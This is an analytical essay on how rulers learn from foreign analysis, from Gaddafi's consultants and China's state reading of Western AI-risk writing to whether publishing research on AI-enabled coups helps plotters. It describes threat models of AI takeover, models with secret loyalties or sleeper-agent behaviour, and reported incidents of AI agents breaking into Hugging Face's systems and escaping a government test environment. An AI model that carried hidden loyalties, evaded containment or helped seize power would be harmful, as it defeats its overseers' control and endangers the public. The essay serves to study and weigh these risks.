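Firms that work for foreign governments in the United States must register under FARA, the law that Georgia copied. Their filings show that these governments regularly buy publicity. The public-relations firm Qorvis declared a Saudi retainer of $279,500 a month, or about $3.4 million a year, according to *Saudis, Ex-Spies and a DC Socialite* (2018). In July 2025, Myanmar's military government hired the Washington lobbying firm DCI Group for $3 million a year to help rebuild relations with the United States.

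The filings are incomplete. Mother Jones' *DOJ Shows Sudden Interest in Undisclosed Foreign Lobbying* (2011) found that the government had brought only three indictments under the law since 1966 and won no criminal case. Testimony by the watchdog group POGO (2017) reports that lobbyists rarely meet the deadline for filing the material they distribute.

Enforcement has since become harder in some respects. A 2024 appeals ruling bars the government from suing to make a firm register once its work has ended, which leaves criminal prosecution (Jenner & Block's *DC Circuit Upholds Bar on Retroactive Registration for Former Foreign Agents*). In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under the law to conduct resembling traditional espionage. A firm in Monitor's position would now have less reason to register late.

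FARA is also limited to work inside the United States, so advice that a firm gives to a ministry in Riyadh would not normally appear. Counting filings would therefore make rulers seem more interested in publicity, and less interested in analysis, than they are.

Public relations may work to some extent. In the 1980s, the political scientists Jarol Manheim and Robert Albritton examined New York Times coverage of six countries that had hired American public-relations firms in the 1970s, and found that the countries' image generally improved. But governments tend to hire such firms when their reputation is unusually bad, so some improvement would be likely anyway.

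Scholars call it "reputation laundering" when rulers with a bad record seek respectability through links to respected people and institutions. Aronczyk likens Monitor's work to a second foreign intervention in Libya, alongside the Western military campaign of 2011. The Harvard law professor Detlev Vagts told Kumar and Zauzmer that the professors were, in a sense, lending Harvard's name to Gaddafi.

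### What a contract buys that a book does not

Gaddafi's government paid Monitor $3 million a year for a service tailored to Libya, although everything Fukuyama, Nye and Putnam had published would have cost only a few hundred dollars. Monitor matched visitors to officials, suggested topics for their conversations and followed up afterwards. Gaddafi could also question the authors in person. Readers can't do that with a book, but AI systems can now answer their questions too.

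McKinsey's slides show how specific bought analysis could be. They covered one country for one month and gave the names of online critics. A political scientist might instead publish an article on how online criticism spreads under austerity, using data from several countries. Academic ethics rules would normally keep a scholar from publishing a list of critics, so a government that wanted one would have to compile it or have someone else do it.

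A contract also lets a ruler ask questions he would be embarrassed to ask in public. Monitor marked its summary confidential, and a 2007 memo about the project went to Gaddafi's intelligence chief, but the memos leaked within about three years. Contracts that never leaked may have dealt with more sensitive subjects, such as how to prevent a coup, so the known cases are a poor guide to what rulers buy.

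Rulers do not always hire Western firms because they lack information. Much of what Libya bought was endorsement, which free publications could not have supplied. Firms also seek out clients. In 2011, a group of Americans offered, without being asked, to help Gaddafi for $10 million, and Libyan officials turned them down within about a week (Truthout's *Group in US Hoped for Big Payday in Offer to Help Qaddafi*). A contract may therefore reflect a firm's salesmanship as much as a need the ruler had already recognised.

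### Consultants as a channel for published research

Monitor Group promised to "summarise relevant texts" for the Libyans before visits, which is the clearest evidence that consultants pass published research to rulers. The document does not include the summaries, but somebody in Gaddafi's government probably received one of Putnam's or Fukuyama's work, which would count as awareness.

One of the visitors, the Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto, known for his work on property rights, lectured in Libya in 2007, and the country's Economic Development Board then agreed on a legal reform project with his institute. This could have become a case of instruction if Libya had carried out the reforms, but Monitor's summary mentions only the agreement.

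Monitor also reported that Fukuyama had assigned Gaddafi's *Green Book*, the statement of his political philosophy, to students at Johns Hopkins University. The firm counted this among the project's results, which suggests that the client cared at least as much about getting Gaddafi's ideas read abroad as about reading outside analysis.

A stronger example is *Moving Saudi Arabia's Economy Beyond Oil*, a plan that McKinsey published in December 2015. Abdulaziz cites a Brookings Institution analysis that credits McKinsey and Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince, with the kingdom's new economic direction. But McKinsey was already advising the Saudi government, so officials could have received the same ideas privately. The report may have done more to explain the policy to investors and the public than to inform the prince.

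Both examples concern economic policy. No document from either case shows a consultant passing on research about protests or coups, the kind of practical help that Soviet advisers gave to client regimes. Consultants could have done so in conversation or in reports that never leaked.

Consultants who want their contracts renewed have the same reason as a ruler's own advisers to tell him only what flatters him. Monitor ended its summary by arguing that it would be "a tremendous lost opportunity" if Libya did not continue the programme.

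## Translations, journals and state reading programmes: how China follows Western AI strategy and AI risk writing

Gaddafi hired consultants to summarise foreign scholars. The Chinese government employs its own readers, on a far larger scale, to follow foreign publications on science and technology. Party journals and university institutes also follow Western writing on AI, including warnings that advanced systems could escape human control. A reader in Beijing could use this material to copy a technique, learn about a danger, or look for a means of political control, and evidence of one use is not evidence of the others.

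### A state system for reading foreign science

*China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang, 2019) traces the system to the years soon after the founding of the People's Republic in 1949. The new government wanted enough foreign technology to skip much basic research. It sent students abroad, invited foreign experts and built a service that monitors scientific literature around the clock. The institutions that collect documents include the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China and its military counterpart, the China Defense Science and Technology Information Center.

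CSET, the Georgetown centre that published their study, puts the staff at about 100,000, counting analysts, field operatives and people who collect open sources. The statutes behind the work date back to 1958, and more than a dozen journals support it. Chinese agencies turn to open sources first, whereas American ones mostly use them to support secret reporting. Hannas's *Testimony before the Senate Small Business and Entrepreneurship Committee* describes the work as an academic discipline in China, with its own degrees, manuals and careers.

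The figure of 100,000 should be treated with some caution. Hannas also gave it to a House committee, but his testimony and the CSET estimate are not independent counts. He is a former CIA officer who, according to The Washington Times (2023), told lawmakers that American monitoring of foreign technology was "frankly pathetic", so a large number helped his case. Hannas and Chang also include talent spotters at factories and laboratories among these workers, so many of the 100,000 may do little reading.

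They also work on science and technology, so the figure does not show how many of them read foreign writing on politics or strategy. Even if only one in 1,000 did, there would still be 100 professional readers, far more than it takes to cover a field as small as AI-enabled coups.

The system at first targeted components for weapons and other products, then the technology for making those components, and then basic science. Hannas and Chang argue that early access is critical in AI because algorithms are so abstract. In July 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, published an AI plan that called for cooperating with leading foreign institutes, recruiting abroad and buying foreign companies.

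This is clear evidence of instruction, because the state set out to obtain foreign methods and apply them. It is harder to tell when those methods were decisive. Hannas and Chang reject the idea that China only copies, and Chinese companies now build some of the world's strongest models. Outsiders also usually can't tell which office ordered the collection of technology for a particular state project. Political ideas will be at least as hard to trace as engineering, which often results in a visible product.

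### Party journals, reading clubs and university institutes

Xi Jinping has twice chaired study sessions on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, according to Yu Xiaohui (2026), who runs a state research institute for information technology. Yu's article, published in the party journal *Qiushi*, was a briefing on the state of AI research and competition.

The material that circulates at lower levels is varied. In September 2026 the Chang'an Avenue Reading Club in Beijing published Zhou Li's essay *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026). Zhou draws on American benchmark results, an American firm's forecast of electricity demand, company announcements and foreign press reports. He notes that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came fourth out of 189 in one independent comparison. An official who read the essay would learn a good deal about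 the American AI industry without reading a foreign publication.

University institutes are in closer contact with Western analysts. In February 2026, researchers from Tsinghua University met in Munich with counterparts from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. A month later, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (2026) published *Misuse of AI by Non-State Actors*, a set of six essays on a subject the two sides had discussed. This fits the theory that lessons pass mainly through personal contact. But the Tsinghua researchers may have chosen the subject beforehand, and the talks may also have influenced the Americans.

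Chinese scholars also criticise the ideas they come across. Su and Jia (2025), in *Beyond the Nuclear Analogy Trap*, object to treating AI as a new kind of nuclear weapon and copying the rules for nuclear technology. They argue that this ignores large differences in how the two technologies work and cause harm, and that it makes competition between China and the United States look like the Cold War, leaving out every other country. A state research fund paid for the work. A government that received this article would learn about both the nuclear analogy and reasons to reject it.

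### How fast Western warnings arrive

On 8 September 2026, the American news site Axios reported that three researchers at the AI company Anthropic feared AI could escape control and destroy humanity within the decade. By the morning of 10 September, China's state-run Guangming Online was carrying an account of the warning from the newspaper *Global Times*. *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates that account into English.

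*Global Times* relayed the warning but attacked Anthropic's proposal to slow AI development as a Cold War tactic.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI on 13 September. It did not mention human extinction, according to *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column in The Straits Times. Chen's main worry was that people would use deepfakes and influence operations to damage social stability. His second was cyberattacks that expose sensitive data. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, adds that he named Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model as possible dangers to China's critical infrastructure. Chen had probably seen the Anthropic researchers' warning, since the state press had just covered it, but he wrote about threats his ministry was already responsible for fighting.

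Longer texts also reach China quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the direction of the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in February. By 24 February, Liu and Yuan (2026) had published a commentary on it, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, for a Fudan University research centre.

A third text, an interview in *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, reached a much larger audience. A commentator for the paper interviewed the AI researcher Zeng Yi about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, a few months after an open letter called for a temporary prohibition on developing it. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) mentions the letter when introducing the interview. In the Chinese text (People's Daily, 2026), Zeng doubts that today's usual method of teaching models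 human values, which relies on people's feedback, would work on a superintelligence. He would rather slow down slightly and make AI safe than rush into disaster.

The interview shows that a party newspaper was willing to print an argument for going more slowly. It does not show that the letter persuaded Zeng, who could have reached his views through his own research. None of this coverage shows that anyone took instruction from the warnings either, because translating a warning is evidence only of awareness.

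Some of the coverage also promoted Chinese policy. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, published a survey of AI governance two days before a major AI conference in Shanghai. Its reporter cited the dangers of Mythos, a United Nations scientific panel and a warning from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, then presented China's open models and diplomacy as part of the answer. This is a mild form of pretext, because the foreign warnings lent authority to a policy China already had.

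### Loss of control in Chinese policy

Chinese regulators had written about losing control of AI well before the September warnings. The table draws on the Reuters report and Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) for the latest version of the national safety framework.

| Date | Document or speech | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | AI safety framework | Future AI might gain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control |
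| September 2025 | Expanded framework | AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence; developers and users should prevent loss of control |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | Developers should get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and at recovering from it |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | AI should always remain under human control |
| By October 2026 | Latest framework | AI may show a self-accelerating trend |

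The 2024 scenario resembles one that Western writers on AI risk had described for at least a decade, in which a system gathers resources and power because they help with almost any goal. The drafters had probably met this idea, directly or through Chinese researchers. But in the Chinese framework, self-awareness is part of the danger, whereas Western authors usually argue that a system could seek power without being conscious.

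Real incidents may also have changed official thinking. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. These incidents could explain why the subject received more attention in the autumn of 2026, but they came too late to explain the frameworks of 2024 and 2025.

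So Western writing may well have had what Carol Weiss called a conceptual influence here, gradually changing how officials thought about AI. A record of the drafting, such as a memo that attached a translated paper to a proposed clause, would strengthen the case. Without one, it is hard to separate foreign influence from the work of Chinese engineers who could see the same problem in their own models.

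### The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026

*Qiushi* went further on 16 November 2026 with *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, an essay published under the name Qing Yuan. Qing wrote that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differed from what humans expected and might even threaten human survival.

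According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The journal's website repeated the warning on 27 November in a shorter article, *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?*, so the editors evidently did not consider it a mistake.

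The warning is one sentence long and follows passages on faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing uses all of these to argue that no country can manage the risks of AI alone.

Qing cites no Western work on AI risk, and the essay's named sources are Xi's speeches and World Bank figures. The vocabulary may suggest Western influence, because the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s and later writers on AI risk took up the phrase. But jacquesthibs points out that some Chinese readers understand Qing's term more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. Good's phrase had also been in use for so long that using it would not point to any particular text.

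The essay's safety policy has a much closer source in Xi's speech of July 2026, which ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, then for stronger safeguards against misuse and for lasting human control. Qing, a party author, repeats these demands in the same order and in nearly the same words, so the policy came from the party leader. The quoted passage does not mention human survival, however, so the source of Qing's most striking claim remains unknown.

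Qing does not propose slowing AI development. The essay supports:

- a larger role for the United Nations and for the World AI Cooperation Organization, which opened in Shanghai in 2026
- shared tools for spotting deepfakes, tracing software flaws and testing AI systems
- computing power and training for developing countries
- early cooperation on less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health
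- each country's right to choose its own form of regulation, with room for industry to experiment

Qing also criticises unnamed countries, clearly the United States and its allies, for restricting exports and forming exclusive clubs. China already held most of these positions. If Western warnings influenced the essay, they changed how seriously Qing described the danger more than what Qing wanted governments to do.

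Diplomacy may explain the timing. Xi met Donald Trump at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the essay appeared, and Trump said the next day that they had agreed to create "joint guardrails" for AI. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the two governments had agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI, with a session due in November. A warning about human survival would have given Chinese officials a respectable reason to cooperate with a rival. The editors therefore had a motive to print it regardless of what they had been reading, though the warning could still have been sincere.

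Chinese companies do not seem to share Qing's alarm. They are openly pursuing something close to the process that Qing describes as a possible threat to human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to train itself completely, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea".

### Looking for means of political control

Chinese authors discuss AI and power mainly as a problem between countries. Qing cites figures showing that a few rich countries have 87 per cent of large AI models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. Wang and Jiang, writing for the research centre at Fudan, describe a small number of countries and leading companies concentrating computing power, data and influence over standards. A Western author writing about AI-enabled coups would worry instead about the concentration of power inside a single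 state.

In these writings, misuse also tends to come from someone other than the government. The Tsinghua essays deal with terrorists and international criminal groups. In an earlier *Qiushi* article, summarised by Trivium China (2026), Chen listed foreign-backed subversion among six threats to the country. He also pointed to the use of AI for choosing targets, supporting decisions and "cognitive warfare" in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. This suggests that Chen was learning from a war he could observe, as other rulers learned from uprisings, and did not need Western strategy papers to notice these uses of AI.

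Zhou comes closest to discussing whom a military AI system obeys. He cites foreign reports that American forces used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran, and notes that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He concludes that the American government is deeply divided over who controls AI. A coup plotter would need to gain that control himself, but Zhou presents the division as an American weakness.

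The *Qiushi* essay does not mention coups, and none of these arguments about concentration or misuse concerns a leader or faction using AI to take over a state. Neither the essay nor the arguments are direct evidence that Chinese readers have adopted methods of political control from Western writing on AI.

These are a few texts from an enormous literature, and public silence on this subject is weak evidence that nobody has considered it. An author in a party journal could hardly ask whether the party's leader might use AI to free himself from the officials and soldiers he depends on. The party has cared about the army's loyalty at least since it studied the Soviet collapse, so an analyst who did consider the question would probably write for a few senior officials, in a paper that would not appear on a university website.

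The Chinese state also needs foreign ideas less for political uses of AI than it did for engineering. After protests, its police bought face recognition from Chinese companies to deal with problems they already understood. A ministry with that experience could work out other political uses of AI on its own.

In safety research, learning about a danger is hard to separate from finding a means of control. Xi wants AI to remain under human control, but that does not specify which humans should control it. A method that stops a model from disobeying its developers could also stop it from refusing a ruler's order to help arrest his opponents. If a Chinese laboratory adopted such a method from a Western paper, its engineers might be trying to prevent an AI from escaping, while the government might value the method because it made the AI obedient. The laboratory's published results could look the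 same whichever purpose the work served.

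## What the record predicts for published analysis of AI-enabled power grabs

The main study of AI-enabled coups is recent. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) in April of that year. They expect the likeliest plotters to be leaders of top AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and they think such a coup could happen even in an established democracy. They name three risk factors:

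- Singular loyalty: a leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him, and so no longer need people's support.
- Secret loyalty: somebody could build AI systems that appear to serve an institution but really serve him.
- Exclusive access: a few people could keep for themselves AI that far surpasses human experts in fields such as strategy and hacking.

Gene Sharp taught activists to withdraw the cooperation that rulers depend on, and in "AI-Enabled Coups", Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that AI could let a ruler do without that cooperation. The three risk factors they identify all require AI much more capable than any that existed when the paper came out in April 2025. Their recommendations include rules against AI systems helping with coups, audits of AI systems for secret loyalties, and access to advanced AI for several independent bodies.

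The paper cites the books on coups by Naunihal Singh and Erica De Bruin, and De Bruin commented on it. So research on coups has reached people who want to prevent them. It is harder to show that it has reached plotters.

Few others work on the subject. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a page from a career-advice organisation, counts a few dozen people trying to reduce the risk. Hadshar, who wrote the page, adds in *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* that these people have no agreed way of thinking about it. Some worry mainly about the head of an AI company and others about a head of state, so a plotter would not find a settled body of advice.

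### What has been said about the danger of publishing

Writers on AI-enabled coups have published little about whether their work could help a plotter. The main text of the Forethought report does not discuss it. The clearest treatment is a short passage in which 80,000 Hours lists three ways that work against power concentration could backfire. It could rouse opposition from people who stand to gain, "directly give power-seeking actors ideas", or start a scramble to seize power before others do. 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now instead of working on it directly, and says that safeguards are harder to misuse than detailed threat modelling (step-by-step analysis of how a power grab could happen).

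Davidson wants more of that modelling. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, on AXRP, he said that it could suggest new safeguards, such as requiring AI companies to deposit copies of their models in a secure place. Inspectors could then test the copies years later with better tools, which would make it much riskier for a company leader to build a secret loyalty into a model. This is a good argument for doing the modelling, but a weaker one for publishing all of it, because a small group could develop the safeguard and publish only that.

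Both sources recommend less adversarial language. Davidson prefers to talk about "system integrity" rather than preventing secret loyalties. Milder wording may win over officials who would resent being treated as suspects, but it would hardly stop a determined reader from seeing what the safeguard is for.

### Company leaders, heads of state and officers as readers

The leader of an AI company would learn little about the technology from the Forethought report. Anthropic's researchers had already worked on "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a particular condition changes their behaviour. The leader might know less about soldiers and constitutions, but could hire experts in both.

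A company leader planning an AI-enabled coup has no comparable predecessor to copy. Davidson told AXRP that corporate coups have few precedents, mostly involving rich American companies in very poor countries, such as the fruit company behind the phrase "banana republic". He knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to seize power.

Heads of state have more to draw on, including their security services, their own past and other rulers. Some governments are also openly planning to replace officials with AI. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Neither plan is a coup, and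 both governments may mainly want to save money. But rulers can get the idea that machines could do their subordinates' work from such announcements, without reading a think tank's analysis.

Military officers are used to studying earlier coups, as the Philippine mutineers did. None of those coups depended on AI, so an officer would have to guess which lessons still apply.

The best reason to think that texts might matter more here than in the past is that nobody has yet seen an AI-enabled coup succeed or fail, and rulers have usually paid more attention to what happened to their peers than to books. The Forethought report includes several invented scenarios, and if Weyland is right that people overrate vivid cases, readers may remember these better than the general argument. Once someone makes a serious attempt, would-be plotters will probably study that instead of the texts.

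### An illustrative estimate

The possible harm from publishing depends on how many people could carry out such a coup, how many of them the analysis reaches, how many learn something they lacked, and how many succeed because of it. Suppose there are 20 capable actors, half of whom the analysis reaches. If 5 per cent of those learn something they lacked, and 10 per cent of the learners succeed because of it, the expected number of extra successful coups is

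20 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.05

or a chance of about one in 20 that publication causes a coup. These inputs are invented to show how the calculation works, and the result is very sensitive to them.

| | Few readers learn anything | Many readers learn something |
|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | 20 | 20 |
| Share reached | 50% | 50% |
| Share of those who learn something they lacked | 5% | 30% |
| Share of learners who succeed because of it | 10% | 10% |
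| Extra successes | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Cut in existing risk needed to break even | 5% | 30% |

The last row assumes that one AI-enabled coup would have succeeded anyway. Publication then does more good than harm if its warnings reduce that risk by more than 5 per cent in the first case, or 30 per cent in the second. If the warnings protect equally well against the extra coups, the thresholds fall to 4.8 and 23 per cent.

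Forethought noted in April 2025 that only three companies had ever led on one difficult science test, and it expected the number of leading AI projects to shrink. Adding heads of state and senior officers in the few countries that host such projects could bring the number of actors capable of an AI-enabled power grab to near 20. The number would be much higher if renting AI from a foreign company were enough.

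**Share reached.** Half may be too low an estimate. The report addresses its recommendations to AI developers and governments, so the people it is most important to persuade either work alongside the most likely plotters or are the most likely plotters themselves. China also employs people to follow foreign writing on technology. Limiting who reads the analysis would make it less useful as a warning.

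The historical record supports the lower figure for the share who learn something, since none of the lessons counted in the case studies of authoritarian regimes came mainly from published analysis. The argument for 30 per cent is that the rulers in those studies could watch their peers, and an actor who cannot might learn more from a text.

There is almost no evidence on what share of actors would succeed because of a published text. General Oufkir may have had an annotated handbook, but his plot failed, and research on coups suggests that a plotter's rank matters more than anything he reads. If one in 20 actors would succeed without the text, their average chance of success is 5 per cent. Adding 10 percentage points would triple that chance, which seems a lot for a text to achieve.

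One argument for a larger effect is that published analysis might alert people to a chance to seize power that they hadn't noticed. Forethought suggests that many people might be opportunists, who would seize power only if they had an easy chance. But opportunists would also be the easiest plotters to stop, because a safeguard that removed the easy chance might be enough.

The existing risk also matters. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent, a figure he called "very made up". He based it partly on imagining two steps with a 40 per cent chance each, which gives 16 per cent, and wondered whether the total should be higher because a company leader and a president could each attempt a coup.

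If five of the 20 actors are American, the other inputs imply 0.0125 extra successes in the United States in the first case and 0.075 in the second. To offset these, warnings would have to cut Davidson's 10 per cent risk by an eighth or by three quarters. Publishing looks much worse here only because the assumed gain of 10 percentage points is so large relative to an American actor's starting chance of 2 per cent, which would rise to 12. If a text instead tripled each learner's chance, the break-even points would stay at 5 and 30 per cent.

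### How much warnings could help

Evidence about the benefits of warnings is no better than evidence about their harms. Luttwak believed governments had used his handbook to protect themselves, but offered little proof. 80,000 Hours points out that preventing extreme concentration of power is in almost everyone's interest, including that of most powerful people today. A warning therefore has many more potential users than a plot. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, a proposal for research on safeguards, argues that authoritarian actors already enjoy a "power surplus", so even small improvements in defence matter. If that is right, defenders may gain more from the same information than plotters.

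A safeguard may also shift risk instead of removing it, as Hadshar warned in an interview with Qureshi in December 2025. Government oversight of AI companies, for example, could make a coup by a company leader harder but one by a president easier. Suppose that without oversight, the expected number of successful coups is 0.5 by company leaders and 0.5 by presidents. If oversight cuts the figure for company leaders to 0.3 but raises the one for presidents to 0.6, the total falls by 10 per cent. Someone who counted only the effect on company leaders would think the total had fallen by 20 per cent.

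### Pretexts and scrambles

The estimate covers only readers who learn how to seize power. The record suggests that governments would more often use such writing as a pretext. A president who wanted control of a leading AI company could quote warnings about its chief executive and leave out the warnings about presidents, much as Russian officials quoted RAND's options without the ratings. Forethought's report advises against putting all advanced AI development into one project unless other risks make it necessary, and calls for strong checks on any such project. A president would have to ignore this advice, but could still cite the report's analysis of companies as a reason for acting.

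Such a pretext could be decisive, because legislators who would normally resist a takeover of a private company might accept one if they believed it prevented a coup. Honest officials would also be hard to tell from dishonest ones, because both would ask for more control over the company and give the same reason.

Warnings about AI-enabled coups could set off a scramble for power by making a company leader or president more afraid that a rival will act first, even if the warnings taught him no method. A closer precedent is the fear that led many South Americans to accept military rule after Castro's victory in Cuba. The comparison is imperfect because Castro's revolution had already happened, and a warning about a hypothetical coup will probably frighten fewer people.

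### AI assistants as readers of scholarship

A ruler who wanted to use research on coups once needed somebody to find it, understand it and apply it to his country. Gaddafi's government paid a consulting firm to summarise texts and bring their authors to Libya. An AI assistant can now do much of this work for anyone who asks. A general could ask how to keep the presidential guard loyal and receive De Bruin's findings without hearing her name. Previously, he could have learned from her research unknowingly only through a human adviser.

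AI assistants make it easier for scholarship to reach plotters, but they also make any one text less important, because a capable assistant can combine older books on coups with news about AI and reach many of the same conclusions. Suppose assistants raise the share of actors reached from 50 to 90 per cent and double the share who learn something, from 5 to 10 per cent. The expected number of extra successes rises from 0.05 to 0.18. But if the assistant could have given equally useful advice without the new text in three cases out of four, publishing that text adds only 0.045 expected successes.

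An AI assistant that summarises research well may still give bad advice. Davidson expected AI to become good at strategic planning later than at coding and mathematics, because developers can check code and proofs automatically but must wait to see whether a political plan works. Scholars also disagree about whether rival armed forces prevent coups, and an assistant cannot settle that just by reading their articles. 80,000 Hours adds that AI advisers might subtly favour the companies that built them, which should worry a ruler who relies on a foreign company's AI.

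Forethought recommends that developers train assistants to refuse to help with coups and keep records of how people use them. It warns, however, that some of what a plotter needs looks like legal activity, such as lobbying, and that a suspicious pattern may appear only over many conversations. It still favours sharing AI's strategic abilities widely, because they are most dangerous when only one person has them. On that view, it is safer for an assistant to explain coup research to everybody than only to the president.

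AI companies' records could also provide better evidence of what officials learn from, since a record of an official's questions would reveal much more than a book on his shelf. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on accounts they have banned for misuse, including some they link to governments. But these reports cover only the misuse that a company noticed and chose to publish, and they rarely show what the user did with the answers. If an official runs a downloaded model on his ministry's computers, the developer has no record of his questions.

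### How much AI can do for an autocrat

Even a text that teaches a ruler a method does little harm if the method does not work. In 2026, political scientists disagreed about how much AI helps autocrats.

In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) argue that AI gives repressive governments scale, speed and efficiency, and that falling costs have brought it within reach of poorer ones. On the index they use, average digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. They call AI a big factor in the rise, but the index also covers internet shutdowns and censorship, which governments can carry out without AI. They also describe how protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh used smartphones and social media to force out their leaders.

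Government purchases support the claim that AI surveillance has spread. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites a study that found 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on it. The head of Russia's Investigative Committee said new software had identified hundreds of suspects from video footage, according to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*. He had an obvious reason to exaggerate, and neither example shows how well the systems protect a ruler.

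*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that prediction software leaves autocrats with a dilemma. Suppose a ruler uses it to screen 10,000 officers, ten of whom are plotting a coup. A low threshold for suspicion might catch nine plotters but also flag 500 loyal officers, while a high threshold might flag only 20 loyal officers but miss six plotters. Arresting 500 loyal officers could provoke a coup, and six plotters may be enough to start one.

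Better software would reduce both kinds of error, but Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the dilemma will remain because real threats are rare, people adapt to surveillance, and officials manipulate the figures. They say China swings between tightening control and abruptly loosening it, and cite the end of its "zero covid" policy after protests in late 2022. That example shows a government reversing course after pushing people too far, but it is weaker evidence about prediction software because local officials were enforcing the lockdowns.

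Surveillance can still help a ruler without solving this problem, as face recognition may have helped the Chinese police. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, a commentary from the peace research institute PRIO, accepts that surveillance may suppress some dissent but notes that the world's most digitally surveilled population still protests. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem*, adds that a regime needs enforcers to act on what the cameras record, and they can shirk, defect or disobey.

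Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier similarly think AI could ease an autocrat's trade-off between loyal and capable subordinates, by monitoring officials or replacing them. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

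A ruler who replaces officials with AI comes to depend on the engineers who maintain it, and cannot easily judge their work. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes betrayed them. An engineer who had made a deal with a challenger could delay a warning by a few hours. Many autocracies would also have to rent their most advanced systems from abroad. Gunitsky writes that in June 2026 an American export order barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

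This conflicts less with the Forethought report than it seems to. Gunitsky describes AI that needs human engineers, at least for the foreseeable future, while Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about what happens once AI can do the engineers' work. They disagree mostly about when, or whether, that will happen. Until AI can do that work, a plotter needs cooperation from technical staff, any of whom could expose him.

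A ruler could also learn from sceptical articles like these. Someone who read about digital praetorians might appoint two rival teams of engineers to check each other, as earlier rulers did with their armies. But governments already knew they depended on engineers. In 2022, four years before Gunitsky and Schneier's article, Russia began offering technology workers deferments from conscription after many of them fled the country. The article may do more to discourage an opportunist, who would learn that the engineers running an automated state could still betray him.
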